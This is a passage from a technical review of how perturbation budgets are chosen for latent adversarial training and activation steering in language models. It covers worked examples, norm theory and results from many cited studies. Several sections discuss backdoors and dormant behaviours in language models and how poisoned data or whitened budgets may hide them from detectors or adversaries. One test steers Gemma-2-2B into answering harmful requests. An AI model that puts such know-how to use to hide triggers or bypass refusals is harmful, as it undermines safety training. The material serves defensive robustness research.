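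### A worked example

This example uses an activation with three uncorrelated components and variances Σ = diag(100, 1, 0.01), so the standard deviations are 10, 1 and 0.1. The output sensitivities are G = diag(0.01, 1, 0.0001), the gradient is g = (1, 1, 1), and the required gain is 3. The numbers are invented, chosen to separate the three norms as clearly as possible.

For the Euclidean norm, M⁻¹g = g and gᵀg = 3, so δ = (1, 1, 1). For the whitened norm, Σg = (100, 1, 0.01) and gᵀΣg = 101.01, so δ is Σg multiplied by 3/101.01. For the output-sensitivity norm, G⁻¹g = (100, 1, 10,000) and gᵀG⁻¹g = 10,101, so δ is G⁻¹g multiplied by 3/10,101. The output cost in the table is ½δᵀGδ, the estimated KL divergence in nats.

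| Norm that chooses δ | δ | Whitened length | Output cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (1, 1, 1) | 10.05 | 0.505 |
| Whitened | (2.97, 0.03, 0.0003) | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Output-sensitivity | (0.03, 0.0003, 2.97) | 29.7 | 0.00045 |

The Euclidean choice does badly on both measures. It moves the third component by ten standard deviations, and its step in the second component causes nearly all of its effect on the output. The whitened choice moves almost entirely along the first component, where a change of 2.97 is normal.

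The output-sensitivity choice reduces the estimated effect on the output by a further factor of 100, but it does so by moving the third component about 30 standard deviations from its usual value. The perturbation with the least estimated effect can therefore lie far off-distribution. The estimate is also unreliable so far from the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim's result for GPT-2 suggests that directions like the third component, with little variance and little effect on the output, may well be common in real models.

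Regularising G by adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry changes the chosen perturbation considerably, to about (1.00, 0.02, 1.98). Its whitened length falls to 19.8, and its effect on the output rises to 0.0054. The added constant is in effect part of the budget, so anyone who reports results for an output-sensitivity norm should report it too.

The formula needs a nonzero gradient, but when an adversary maximises the KL divergence from the original prediction, the gradient is zero at δ = 0, where the divergence is at its minimum. To second order, the adversary's objective is ½δᵀGδ. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) sets up this attack with a Euclidean limit, and Zhang and colleagues note that the strongest perturbation then lies along the top eigenvector of G, the direction to which the output is most sensitive. In the example, this is the second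 component. Under a whitened budget, the first and second components tie, because a step of one standard deviation in either changes the output by 0.5 nats. Under an output-sensitivity budget, all perturbations of full length have the same estimated effect, so the estimate does not determine which one the adversary chooses.

### Projected gradient descent under any quadratic norm

A PGD routine written for a round ball can also handle an ellipsoid after a change of variables. Choose a matrix A with AᵀA = M and let u = Aδ. Then δᵀMδ = uᵀu, so the budget on δ becomes an ordinary Euclidean budget on u. The routine updates and rescales u as usual, with two conversions in each round:

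- Before running the model, compute δ = A⁻¹u and add it to the activation.
- After computing the gradient g with respect to δ, convert it to (A⁻¹)ᵀg, the gradient with respect to u.

A step along (A⁻¹)ᵀg in u moves δ along A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀg = M⁻¹g, which matches the formula. For the whitened norm, A = Σ^(−1/2) and u is measured in standard deviations. In the example, u₁ = δ₁/10 and u₃ = 10δ₃. Gradients scale the opposite way to activations, which is easy to get wrong in code. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) proves the corresponding fact for a simple classifier: multiplying the data by Σ^(−1/2) and the weights by Σ^(1/2) leaves every output unchanged.

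Taking Euclidean gradient steps and using M only to rescale them can make an attack much weaker than the budget allows. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) describes its method this way. If the gradient is constant, every step adds a multiple of g and rescaling changes only the length, so the perturbation settles along g whatever M is. In the example, with a whitened radius of 1, this perturbation gains 0.30, while the best one gains 10.05. In a real network the gradient changes from step to step, so the shortfall may be smaller, but it can still be large.

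### Why equal radii are not comparable

With a radius of 1, the strongest attack in the example gains 1.7 under the Euclidean norm, 10 under the whitened norm and 100 under the output-sensitivity norm. The radii are in different units, so these gains don't show that the last norm is the best one for an adversary. Robustness under one norm also doesn't translate directly into robustness under another. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) proves a trade-off between robustness under different norms.

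Judging each norm by its own measure is also circular. The perturbation chosen under the output-sensitivity norm has the smallest estimated change in the output by construction, just as the one chosen under the whitened norm has the smallest whitened length. A fair comparison requires running the model with each perturbation and measuring benefit and harm the same way for all of them.

One way to do this is to match the intended effect. Wang and colleagues steered models towards a particular verb form, such as "runs" instead of "run", and adjusted each method until that form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the two forms' combined probability. They then compared the unintended change, measured as KL divergence over unrelated tokens. To isolate the effect of the norm, they also ran their own method with G replaced by the identity matrix. On GPT-2 Small, this Euclidean version caused a median of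 1.30 times as much unintended change as the version with G.

That factor is tiny next to the one in the worked example, where the Euclidean choice has 1,134 times the output cost of the best choice. Wang and colleagues derive a ceiling for this ratio,

(κ + 1)² / 4κ

where κ is the largest eigenvalue of G divided by the smallest. The example has κ = 10,000 and a ceiling of about 2,500. In GPT-2 Small, κ is around 50 million or more, which puts the ceiling above 10 million. The two measurements are not quite of the same thing, because the experiment regularised G, took several steps and counted only unintended change. Even so, a very uneven G clearly doesn't guarantee a large benefit. The benefit also depends on how the gradient is spread over the eigenvectors of G, and it vanishes if the gradient lies along just one of them.

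However, matching leaves out every case in which one of the methods never reaches the target. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, Activation Addition reached only 12.7% of its targets, so the comparison covers the cases that suited it best. Studies that match effects should also report how often each method succeeds, as Wang and colleagues do.

The other fair comparison uses whole trade-off curves, which plot benefit against harm for each norm at many radii. In the worked example, harm to the output grows with the square of the gain, so the ranking at a gain of 3 holds at every gain. In a real network, plateaus can make the curves cross, so the norm that looks better can depend on the point at which they are compared. For LAT, a suitable curve would plot robustness to attacks held out of training against lost capability, with a separate search over ε for each norm.

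Erdemir and colleagues used a different rule when they trained detectors for malware, credit risk and spam, choosing the radii so that the perturbations had about the same average Euclidean length. To first order, this favours the Euclidean adversary, which is by definition the strongest at a given Euclidean length. Yet in all three applications, models trained with budgets that accounted for the data's structure resisted realistic attacks better. Attack strength during training is therefore a poor criterion on its own for choosing the norm.

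### The adversary's norm as a regulariser

For a linear classifier, theory gives the exact effect of the norm on training. The classifier computes a score θᵀx from an input x and predicts the class y, either +1 or −1, from the sign of the score. Its margin, yθᵀx, is positive when the prediction is right. The gradient of the score is θ, so by the formula for the strongest attack, the adversary can lower the margin by at most ε√(θᵀM⁻¹θ). Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, use this to remove the inner maximisation altogether. Up to a scaling factor, the loss on each example becomes

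L( yθᵀx − ε√(θᵀM⁻¹θ) )

The dual norm of the weights, √(θᵀM⁻¹θ), is the largest gain that a perturbation of length 1 can achieve. Training against the adversary therefore acts as a regulariser that favours some weights over others, and M determines which ones.

Under a Euclidean budget, the worst-case perturbation reduces the margin by ε‖θ‖, which penalizes large weights equally in every direction. Under a whitened budget, it reduces the margin by ε√(θᵀΣθ), which is ε times the standard deviation of the classifier's score over the data. Large weights on low-variance components are therefore penalized only slightly.

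The output-sensitivity norm behaves differently because G depends on the weights. For a logistic classifier that gives the correct class probability p, G equals p(1 − p)θθᵀ, and the budget lets the adversary shift the score by ε/√(p(1 − p)), whatever θ is. If training makes the classifier less sensitive in some direction, the ball grows in that direction, so the budget does not favor one feature over another. LAT could have the same problem if it recomputed G as the model changed.

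Even the Euclidean case differs from ordinary weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squared weights outside the loss. Tanner and colleagues tuned the weight decay to its best value and found that the test error still depended on ε. They derived exact error rates for normally distributed data, in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow together. If all features are of one type, adversarial training has no benefit once data are plentiful. With two groups of features that were equally useful but not equally robust, protecting the less robust group more strongly reduced the errors caused by attacks but increased ordinary errors, so the total could rise or fall.

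A uniform budget performed well in this setting, where the attacker also had a Euclidean budget. On the image datasets CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST, Tanner and colleagues found that a uniform budget was effective, as was one that allows larger perturbations in low-variance directions, the reverse of a whitened budget. They also found that a large enough training radius neutralises attacks along directions irrelevant to the task without reducing accuracy, whereas defending directions that matter to the task involves a trade-off.

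The weight penalty should also match the adversary's norm. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, compared penalties for adversaries with Mahalanobis budgets. Penalising the weights by the dual of the adversary's norm gave the lowest error under attack, and its advantage grew with ε. Ordinary weight decay matches the dual norm only when the budget is Euclidean, so an experiment that switches to a whitened budget without changing weight decay may put the new norm at a disadvantage. The theory covers linear classifiers with Gaussian data, and applying it to LAT in a deep network is conjecture.

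### Mismatch between the adversary and the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) traces adversarial vulnerability to a mismatch between the norm implied by the data's covariance and the norm that limits the adversary. In its model, two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier uses the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. It gives extra weight to components with little variance, where even a small difference is good evidence about the class. A Euclidean adversary can exploit this because it can move those components as far as any others.

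Ilyas and colleagues replace the fixed radius with a penalty on length, whose strength is C, and show that the attack then increases the loss by

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and d is the number of components. With C = 10 and two components of variance 1, the increase is 0.47. If the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, the total is the same but the increase is 3.12. For a fixed total variance, the damage is least when all variances are equal, so that the data's own metric is Euclidean as well.

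Training against the Euclidean adversary reduces the mismatch. The classifier still learns the right means, but the covariance it learns is a blend of Σ and the identity matrix:

Σᵣ = ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where λ falls as the adversary's radius grows. With λ = 10, variances of 1.8 and 0.2 become about 2.00 and 0.37, so their ratio drops from 9 to 5.3. The classifier relies less on the low-variance component, at some cost in accuracy.

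After the change of variables to whitened coordinates, Σ is the identity matrix and the mismatch disappears. Σᵣ is then a constant multiple of the identity. Training against a whitened adversary therefore doesn't change the sign of any score, so the classifier's decisions stay the same. This suggests that the most natural budget may not give the best training for LAT. If real failures involve unusual changes in low-variance directions, a whitened adversary will seldom produce them. But if no real input can cause such changes, training against a Euclidean adversary makes the model give up useful information without making it safer.

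## Budgets scaled to the natural spread of activations

Whitened budgets measure distance in standard deviations of natural activations. They come in three versions, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

### Three kinds of scaling

Per-neuron scaling divides each component of the perturbation by that component's standard deviation:

size of δ = √((δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + …)

This needs only one number per component, but it ignores correlations between components. Full whitening accounts for them by using the whole covariance matrix Σ. Researchers usually run a principal component analysis (PCA) to find uncorrelated directions, then divide the perturbation's extent along each direction by the activations' standard deviation along it.

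Per-neuron scaling and full whitening can assign very different lengths to the same perturbation. Suppose two components each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Raising both by 0.71 is an ordinary change, but raising one by 0.71 and lowering the other by the same amount is very unusual. Per-neuron scaling gives both changes a length of 1, while full whitening gives the ordinary one a length of 0.71 and the unusual one a length of 10.

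Per-neuron scaling also depends on the coordinate system. It makes most sense where individual neurons are meaningful, such as just after an operation that acts on each neuron separately. As Guda noted, a transformer's residual stream has no preferred directions before training, so its individual components are less natural units for scaling.

A Mahalanobis limit around a class restricts where the activation ends up. Let μ be the mean activation for some class of texts, such as prompts that the model answers truthfully, and Σ the covariance within that class. The limit is

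√((h + δ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h + δ − μ)) ≤ ε

In one dimension, with a class mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and ε = 2, the activation must end up between 6 and 14. An activation of 5 must therefore rise by between 1 and 9, while an activation of 13 can rise by at most 1. A whitened limit on δ alone would let either activation move by up to 4 in either direction, so the second could reach 17.

### Which texts supply the spread, and what floor to set

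All of these budgets depend on the sample of texts used to estimate the spread. Activations vary a lot along a direction that distinguishes Spanish from English in a multilingual sample, but hardly at all in an English one, so the same perturbation along that direction uses more of the budget when the spread is estimated from English text.

Whitening with a covariance estimated from contaminated data can hide the contamination. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which all the poisoned examples lie along a direction where clean data barely vary. The direction of greatest variance doesn't reveal them, because clean data vary more in other directions. Whitening with the covariance of the mixed data doesn't reveal them either, because it gives every direction the same variance, so the detector needs an estimate of the clean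 covariance.

The same effect would change a perturbation budget. If clean activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 along some direction and 1% of the examples are 5 units away, the standard deviation of the mixture is about 0.5. A step of 5 units is then about 10 standard deviations by the mixed estimate and 50 by the clean one. This is a problem for someone detecting backdoors, but it would help a LAT adversary because the budget would allow larger perturbations along the backdoor's direction. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that backdoors tend to leave a detectable trace in the covariance of a network's learned features. Developers who suspect their training data is poisoned might therefore do better to include that data when they estimate Σ for LAT.

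The other choice concerns directions with very little variance. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found that, in six language models, 30 of roughly 5,000 principal components accounted for 40–90% of the variance in residual-stream activations. If the remaining variance is spread evenly over the other components, a whitened ball extends 10 to 39 times as far along a typical top-30 component as along a typical one of the others. These figures pool all layers and rescale every activation to unit length, so the spread at a single layer may differ, but it is unlikely to be close to even.

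Small samples make the problem worse. From 250 activations with 4,096 components, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,847 directions, so dividing by it is impossible. Practitioners can set a minimum variance, add a constant to every variance, or drop the weakest directions. Dropping directions is ambiguous, because two different procedures could both be called PCA whitening. If the adversary searches only within the remaining directions, the ball has zero width along the dropped ones. If the developer instead measures length only in the remaining directions, the budget does not limit movement along the dropped ones, so the ball has infinite width there.

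### Per-neuron scaling in latent adversarial training

Casper and colleagues ran the first of two published LAT experiments with scaled budgets. They scaled the budget because neurons, unlike pixels, may not all have similar distributions. The adversary chose a perturbation within an ordinary norm ball, and they then multiplied each component by that neuron's standard deviation in the current batch. They tried this on an image classifier (ResNet-50), a text classifier (DeBERTa-v3-large) and a text generator (Llama-2-7b-chat), and saw no clear difference from the unscaled budget in any of them.

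This result is not good evidence that the norm is unimportant, for several reasons. Casper and colleagues scaled neurons individually rather than using the full covariance matrix. Under both budgets, they also clipped the perturbed activations to the minimum and maximum of the unperturbed activations "across all neurons in the current batch". If each neuron had its own range, the unscaled budget was already partly adapted to the natural spread. A neuron that varied between −0.1 and 0.1 in the batch could not leave that interval under either budget, so the Euclidean adversary could not make the large changes to low-variance neurons that would have distinguished it from the scaled one. If a single range covered the whole layer, clipping would have limited changes to those neurons much less.

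The floor is also hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues write that they replaced values below some minimum α "to enforce a minimal allowed perturbation", and their printed formula for the perturbation is

max(δ · σ, α)

This formula puts the floor on the product of δ and σ, which can be negative. With δ = −3, σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the product is −0.3 and the formula replaces it with 0.01. Every component of every perturbation would then be positive, so the adversary could never lower an activation. A floor on the standard deviation, δ · max(σ, α), gives −0.3 and fits the written description better. If the code followed the printed formula, the experiment tested a budget that was probably unintended.

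Some of the tasks were also unlikely to show much difference between the two budgets. With one of the two text-generation datasets, the results for unlearning undesirable text lay roughly on a single line whatever the training method. In text classification, LAT's advantage over ordinary adversarial training was only about 1% of the area under the trade-off curve. The image task was more informative because LAT's advantage there was 68% for robustness to new attacks, and the two budgets still gave similar results. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large benefit from per-neuron scaling in that network, at least with clipping.

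### Full whitening in latent adversarial training

Sheshadri and colleagues tried full whitening when training Llama2-7B-chat to unlearn its knowledge of the Harry Potter books. They started from Who's Harry Potter (WHP), which fine-tunes the model on a version of the books with generic details in place of the distinctive ones. A contrastive version, WHP-C, also penalises the model for predicting the original text. In the LAT version, the adversary tries to make the original text more likely.

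For the whitened version, the researchers ran PCA on activations from the original and generic texts, limited the perturbation in whitened coordinates, and converted it back to the original coordinates before adding it to the residual stream. They hoped this would steer the adversary towards coherent features that keep a passage meaningful but stop the model from recognising its source. The choice of texts matters because the covariance Σ describes variation within and between two versions of the same books, rather than in text in general.

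In the same experiment they also switched to a rank-64 adapter, a small set of extra weights that restricts how training can change the model. The table compares this experiment with the main one, which used an unscaled budget. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and higher scores are better. The other columns show GPT-4's grades for how much familiarity with Harry Potter remained when the researchers asked in Spanish, used a jailbreak prompt, or supplied a summary or an extract of the books, and lower grades are better.

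| Experiment | Method | MMLU | Spanish | Jailbreak | Summary | Extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | WHP | 0.463 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| Main | WHP-C | 0.456 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 |
| Main | WHP-C with LAT | 0.439 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| Whitened, with adapter | WHP | 0.437 | 0.041 | 0.116 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Whitened, with adapter | WHP-C | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.130 | 0.095 |
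| Whitened, with adapter | WHP-C with LAT | 0.440 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.119 | 0.083 |

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the new setup unlearned less but had a better trade-off in general capability. The results clearly show the weaker unlearning. In the main experiment, adding LAT to WHP-C cut the remaining familiarity by about two-thirds in Spanish and with a summary, and by about half under the jailbreak. In the whitened experiment, the cuts were 19%, 8% and 4%, respectively.

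The evidence for a better trade-off is less convincing. LAT's MMLU score hardly changed, from 0.439 to 0.440, but the WHP-C baseline fell from 0.456 to 0.432, so LAT went from 0.017 below the baseline to 0.008 above it. Neither WHP nor WHP-C has an adversary, so the norm cannot explain why their scores fell. The adapter seems the most likely cause. It may also have weakened the unlearning, because a model that can change less is less able to respond to an attack, whichever norm bounds it.

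Separating the effects of the norm and the adapter would take four experiments, one for each combination. Sheshadri and colleagues ran two. They speculate that unlearning may be especially well suited to whitening and leave the question to later work.

### Later work on restricted budgets

Nobody appears to have published another LAT test of a whitened budget since 2024. Recent recipes, such as the one in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, still use the plain Euclidean ball, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses the same radius at four depths in three models. In the low-rank version of LAT from He et al., the restriction applies to the changes that training makes to the model, not to the attack budget.

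The closest later test comes from attacks on inputs. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) confines the adversary to a small set of directions, as a whitened budget does when the variance in all other directions is zero. For budgets up to 1.2% of the input's length, its models were as robust as those from 40-step adversarial training, and the method used about as much computation as 2.8 steps. With larger budgets, 40-step training produced more robust models. The experiment shows that a restricted search can be enough for small perturbations, but it didn't test whether high-variance directions are the right restriction, because its directions came from the structure of the network at each input and not from the spread of the data.

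### In-Distribution Steering

Steering offers a more developed use of natural spread. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, choose a separate coefficient for every token so that the steered activation stays close to activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour. The preparation at each layer has four steps:

1. Sort prompts by whether the model naturally shows the behaviour, and record the activation at the last token of each.
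2. Take the difference between the two averages as the steering vector v.
3. Run PCA on both groups together and keep enough components to cover 40% of the variance.
4. In this smaller space, compute the Mahalanobis distance of each positive example from the positive mean. The limit ε is the 95th percentile of these distances.

At run time, the method uses the largest coefficient α that keeps the steered activation within ε. It steers only at layers where the direction v separates the two groups with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) above 0.7.

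The coefficient has a closed form. Let z be the position of the current activation relative to the positive mean, in whitened PCA coordinates, and let w be the steering vector in the same coordinates. The limit is ‖z + αw‖² ≤ ε², which expands to

aα² + bα + c ≤ 0, with a = ‖w‖², b = 2wᵀz, c = ‖z‖² − ε²

As α changes, the activation moves along a straight line, and the allowed region is a ball around the positive mean. If the line crosses the ball, the method takes the far crossing point:

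α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

If the line misses the ball, the quantity under the square root is negative and no coefficient satisfies the limit. The method then uses α = −b/2a, which moves the activation to the point on the line closest to the mean.

Suppose ε = 2 and w = (1, 0). An activation at z = (−4, 1) enters the ball at α = 2.27 and exits at α = 5.73, so the method uses α = 5.73, which moves the activation to (1.73, 1), on the edge of the ball. An activation at (−4, 3) never gets closer than 3 to the center, so the method uses α = 4, which moves it to (0, 3), still outside the ball. An activation at (5, 0) has already gone past the class, and the formula gives α = −3, which moves it back to the edge.

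As in the first of these cases, the method typically uses its budget to aim for the most extreme position it still treats as normal, rather than the middle of the class. Here, about one natural example in 20 lies that far from the mean.

Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. They compared it with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) at fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5, and with Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), which uses

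α = max(0, (λ − vᵀh) / ‖v‖²)

This is the smallest Euclidean step along v that raises the activation's score, vᵀh, to a threshold λ. The table averages the results over the six models. The steering score is the share of undesired answers that steering corrects. If steering makes the answers worse, the score is instead minus the share of desired answers that it spoils. For example, raising the share of desired answers from 40% to 70% scores 0.5. Lower perplexity means more plausible text.

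| Method | Score on seven single-token tasks | Score on three open-ended tasks | Perplexity, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.38 | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| CAA, coefficient 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| CAA, coefficient 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

In-Distribution Steering had the highest average score in both settings, and its text was nearly as plausible as that of the much weaker CAA. MERA did well when the model had to produce a single token, but its text often collapsed over longer answers. In a test of steering Gemma-2-2B into answering harmful requests, MERA had an average coefficient of 0.28 and a perplexity of 18.1, compared with 0.12 and 7.9 for In-Distribution Steering.

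In-Distribution Steering's advantage varied by task. On the same test of harmful requests, CAA with a coefficient of 1 averaged 0.84 over the six models, close to In-Distribution Steering's 0.86, and had lower perplexity on every model. MERA may also have been at a disadvantage, since Vogels and colleagues calibrated its threshold on a dataset of spam messages and used that threshold for everything else.

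The comparison between In-Distribution Steering and CAA doesn't isolate the effect of the whitened norm, because In-Distribution Steering also adjusts the coefficient to each token and selects its layers. A method that adjusted its coefficient in the same way but used a Euclidean ball around the positive mean might have done just as well. Without a test of such a method, the results support adaptive limits in general more than Mahalanobis distance in particular.

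Despite the method's name, the limit applies only to the directions that PCA retains. These hold 40% of the variance, which may mean only a few dozen directions out of thousands, and movement in the others is unrestricted. Vogels and colleagues keep so little because distances are hard to estimate in many dimensions, and because the steering score in their tests on Gemma-2-2B was highest and most stable when they kept between 30% and 42% of the variance. But much of a steering vector's length can lie outside the retained directions, so a steered activation can pass the test and still be very unusual. Loosening ε slightly improved the steering score in the same tests, so the 95th percentile is a compromise rather than a natural boundary.

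### Does separation predict steerability?

If natural spread is the right unit for steering, a steering vector's length in standard deviations should predict its effect better than its raw length. Two studies seem to support this, although they are hard to compare.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and impersonations of public figures. The gap between positive and negative examples of a behaviour had almost no correlation with the behaviour's average strength in the steered text (−0.045, p = 0.756), although they had expected a larger gap to make steering easier.

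*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* divides the gap by the spread within each group. It projects the activations onto the line through the two means and computes

d′ = |difference between the means| / √(average of the two variances)

d′ is the gap between the means of two groups of activations divided by their standard deviation. A gap of 4 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a d′ of 4, while a gap of 8 with a standard deviation of 8 gives only 1 because the groups overlap heavily. Across 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, those with a higher d′ tended to show a larger average steering effect in Llama 2-7B-Chat and fewer questions on which steering backfired. Both correlations were statistically significant.

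These results do not establish that dividing by the spread made the difference. Bas and Novak describe their gap in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the examples express the trait, so they may not have measured raw length. The two studies also used different models, behaviours and measures of success. In the 36 datasets, raw length was also related to steerability, since the more steerable datasets tended to have larger differences between paired activations. Some of that link may come from the method, which adds the steering vector at its full length and measures the effect per unit of coefficient. A longer vector therefore produces a larger perturbation for the same coefficient.

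Another result in the thesis bears on the choice between partial and full whitening. It reports d′ along the direction from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which accounts for the full covariance within each group. For an exact LDA direction, this d′ equals √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), the fully whitened length of the steering vector. The two versions of d′ did not correlate significantly, although the thesis concludes that separation along either line predicts steerability.

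Small samples could explain the mismatch. With 500 positive and 500 negative activations in 4,096 dimensions, LDA can find a direction that separates the groups perfectly even if the separation is partly due to chance. It did separate them completely in one dataset that was hard to steer. The variance along one fixed direction is far easier to estimate than a full covariance matrix, so for steering with a known vector, a budget in units of the spread along that vector may be more reliable than a fully whitened one. A LAT adversary has no fixed direction, so its budget can't be set this way.

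### Dormant behaviour in rarely used directions

The main objection to whitened budgets in LAT rests on three premises:

1. Whitening gives the adversary the least room in directions that ordinary text rarely uses.
2. Backdoors and other dormant behaviours may depend on those directions, because ordinary text does not set them off.
3. LAT is valuable partly because it reaches internal states that no known input produces.

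If all of these are true, whitening takes away the perturbations that developers most want to train against.

Whitening, by definition, restricts movement in directions that vary little on ordinary text. In the earlier three-component example, the whitened choice barely moved the component with the least variance. The severity of this restriction depends on the floor, which is the minimum standard deviation the developer sets. Suppose a component has a standard deviation of 0.01 on ordinary text and triggers bad behaviour when it moves by 5. Without a floor, the adversary would need a radius of 500 to trigger the behaviour. With a floor of 0.5, a radius of 10 is enough. The choice of floor, which researchers usually leave to an appendix, could therefore determine whether the adversary finds the failure.

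Whether dormant behaviours sit in rare directions is much less certain. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that a well-hidden backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions of weight space, where changes have no effect on normal behaviour, since otherwise ordinary testing would probably expose it. But a backdoor could use weights that hardly matter on clean text and still write its result into a residual-stream direction in which activations normally vary a lot. Keenan and colleagues avoid activation-based detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, because attackers can produce harmful behaviour with activations that look normal.

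Attempts to detect unusual behaviour by whitened distance have had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned another. They tested whether the faulty reasoning showed up as activations far from those on trusted prompts. Their best whitened detector, which also had access to unlabelled test examples, scored 0.94 on average for Mistral 7B but 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No detector worked across all models and tasks. So abnormal behaviour only sometimes involves activations that are unusual by this measure.

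*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) provides a clearer counterexample. It studies models of three sizes, from 1 to 24 billion parameters, with backdoors that switch the output language when a trigger appears. The triggers work through components that the models already use to represent the output language, rather than through isolated features. Detecting the trigger may need an unusual signal, but a latent adversary can skip that step and push activations directly along the ordinary direction for, say, German. A whitened budget would allow a large perturbation in that direction. It may not do so for a backdoor whose effect has no counterpart in the model's ordinary behaviour.

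The premise about unreachable states, which Casper and colleagues share, has better support, because a layer's inputs generally can't produce every possible activation. The usual argument is that training on states that never occur can be wasted. The model may even lose useful abilities, as the classifier of Ilyas and colleagues did when it learned to rely less on informative low-variance features.

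Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) give some support to this reply in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They observe that adversarially trained language models still fail when someone rewrites a harmful request in the past tense or translates it, and they attribute this to training that covers too little of the range of realistic prompts. Generating more varied prompts with a second model made their adversarial training considerably more robust. They kept the continuous perturbations and did not vary the shape of the budget. Their result shows that ordinary inputs deserve more attention, which is compatible with also training against a few states that no input produces.

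Casper and colleagues' experiment is a fairly direct test of the objection, because they measured trojan removal under both budgets. If scaling by spread protected trojans from the adversary, the scaled budget should have removed them less well, but no such pattern appeared. Clipping, the floor or the use of per-neuron scaling may have hidden the effect. A stronger test would apply a fully whitened budget to the five models from which Sheshadri and colleagues largely removed backdoors using a Euclidean budget, without knowing the triggers. If the whitened budget failed to remove them at the same loss of capability, this would be the first direct evidence for the objection.

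## Budgets weighted by effect on the output

An output-sensitivity norm measures a perturbation only by what the later layers do with it, which a whitened budget does not take into account. A radius in this norm is therefore in effect a limit on KL divergence.

### From KL divergence to a norm

The last layer of a language model produces a vector λ. The model multiplies λ by one stored vector per token in its vocabulary, wᵢ for token i, and the result wᵢᵀλ is that token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The norm follows in four steps:

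1. A small perturbation δ at an inner layer changes λ by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of all the layers in between.
2. The logit of token i therefore changes by about sᵢ = wᵢᵀJδ.
3. If token i had probability pᵢ, the KL divergence from the old prediction to the new one is ln(Σ pᵢ exp(sᵢ)) − Σ pᵢsᵢ. For small shifts this is about half the variance of the sᵢ, with each token weighted by its probability.
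4. That variance equals (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ), where H is the covariance matrix of the vectors wᵢ under the same weights. H is the Fisher information of the softmax.

Putting these together gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

G is called the pullback Fisher matrix because J pulls H back from the output to the perturbed layer. A budget of K nats corresponds to a radius of √(2K).

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a perturbation changes their logits by 0.2, 0 and −0.1. The weighted variance of these shifts is 0.0156, so the estimate is half that, 0.0078 nats, and the exact divergence is 0.0077. With shifts ten times as large, the estimate is 0.78 and the exact value is 0.60. As Entesari, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), raising all three logits by the same amount gives a divergence of zero, because the softmax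 depends only on differences between logits.

### Steering at the last layer

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) covers the simplest case, in which the perturbation is added to λ itself and J drops out. Given a linear probe β that detects a concept in λ, Euclidean steering adds a multiple of β to λ. Park and colleagues prove that reaching a given probe score with the least KL divergence requires moving the probability-weighted average of the token vectors wᵢ along β instead. They call this dual steering, and a small step of it changes λ in proportion to H⁻¹β.

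When a model assigns nearly all the probability to a few tokens, H is almost singular. Park and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix to H and take many short steps.

In one test, the researchers steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs as it continued a sentence about what it costs US taxpayers "to build and". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while Euclidean steering moved much of it to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Euclidean steering also worked well sometimes, typically when the model already put almost all its probability on such verb pairs and the steering direction suited them.

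### FishBack's direction

Most steering happens many layers before the output. FishBack, Wang and colleagues' method, replaces H with G and β with q = Jᵀβ, the gradient of the probe's score with respect to the activation. The ideal direction is then G⁻¹q, by the general formula for quadratic norms. FishBack's actual direction differs from this in two ways.

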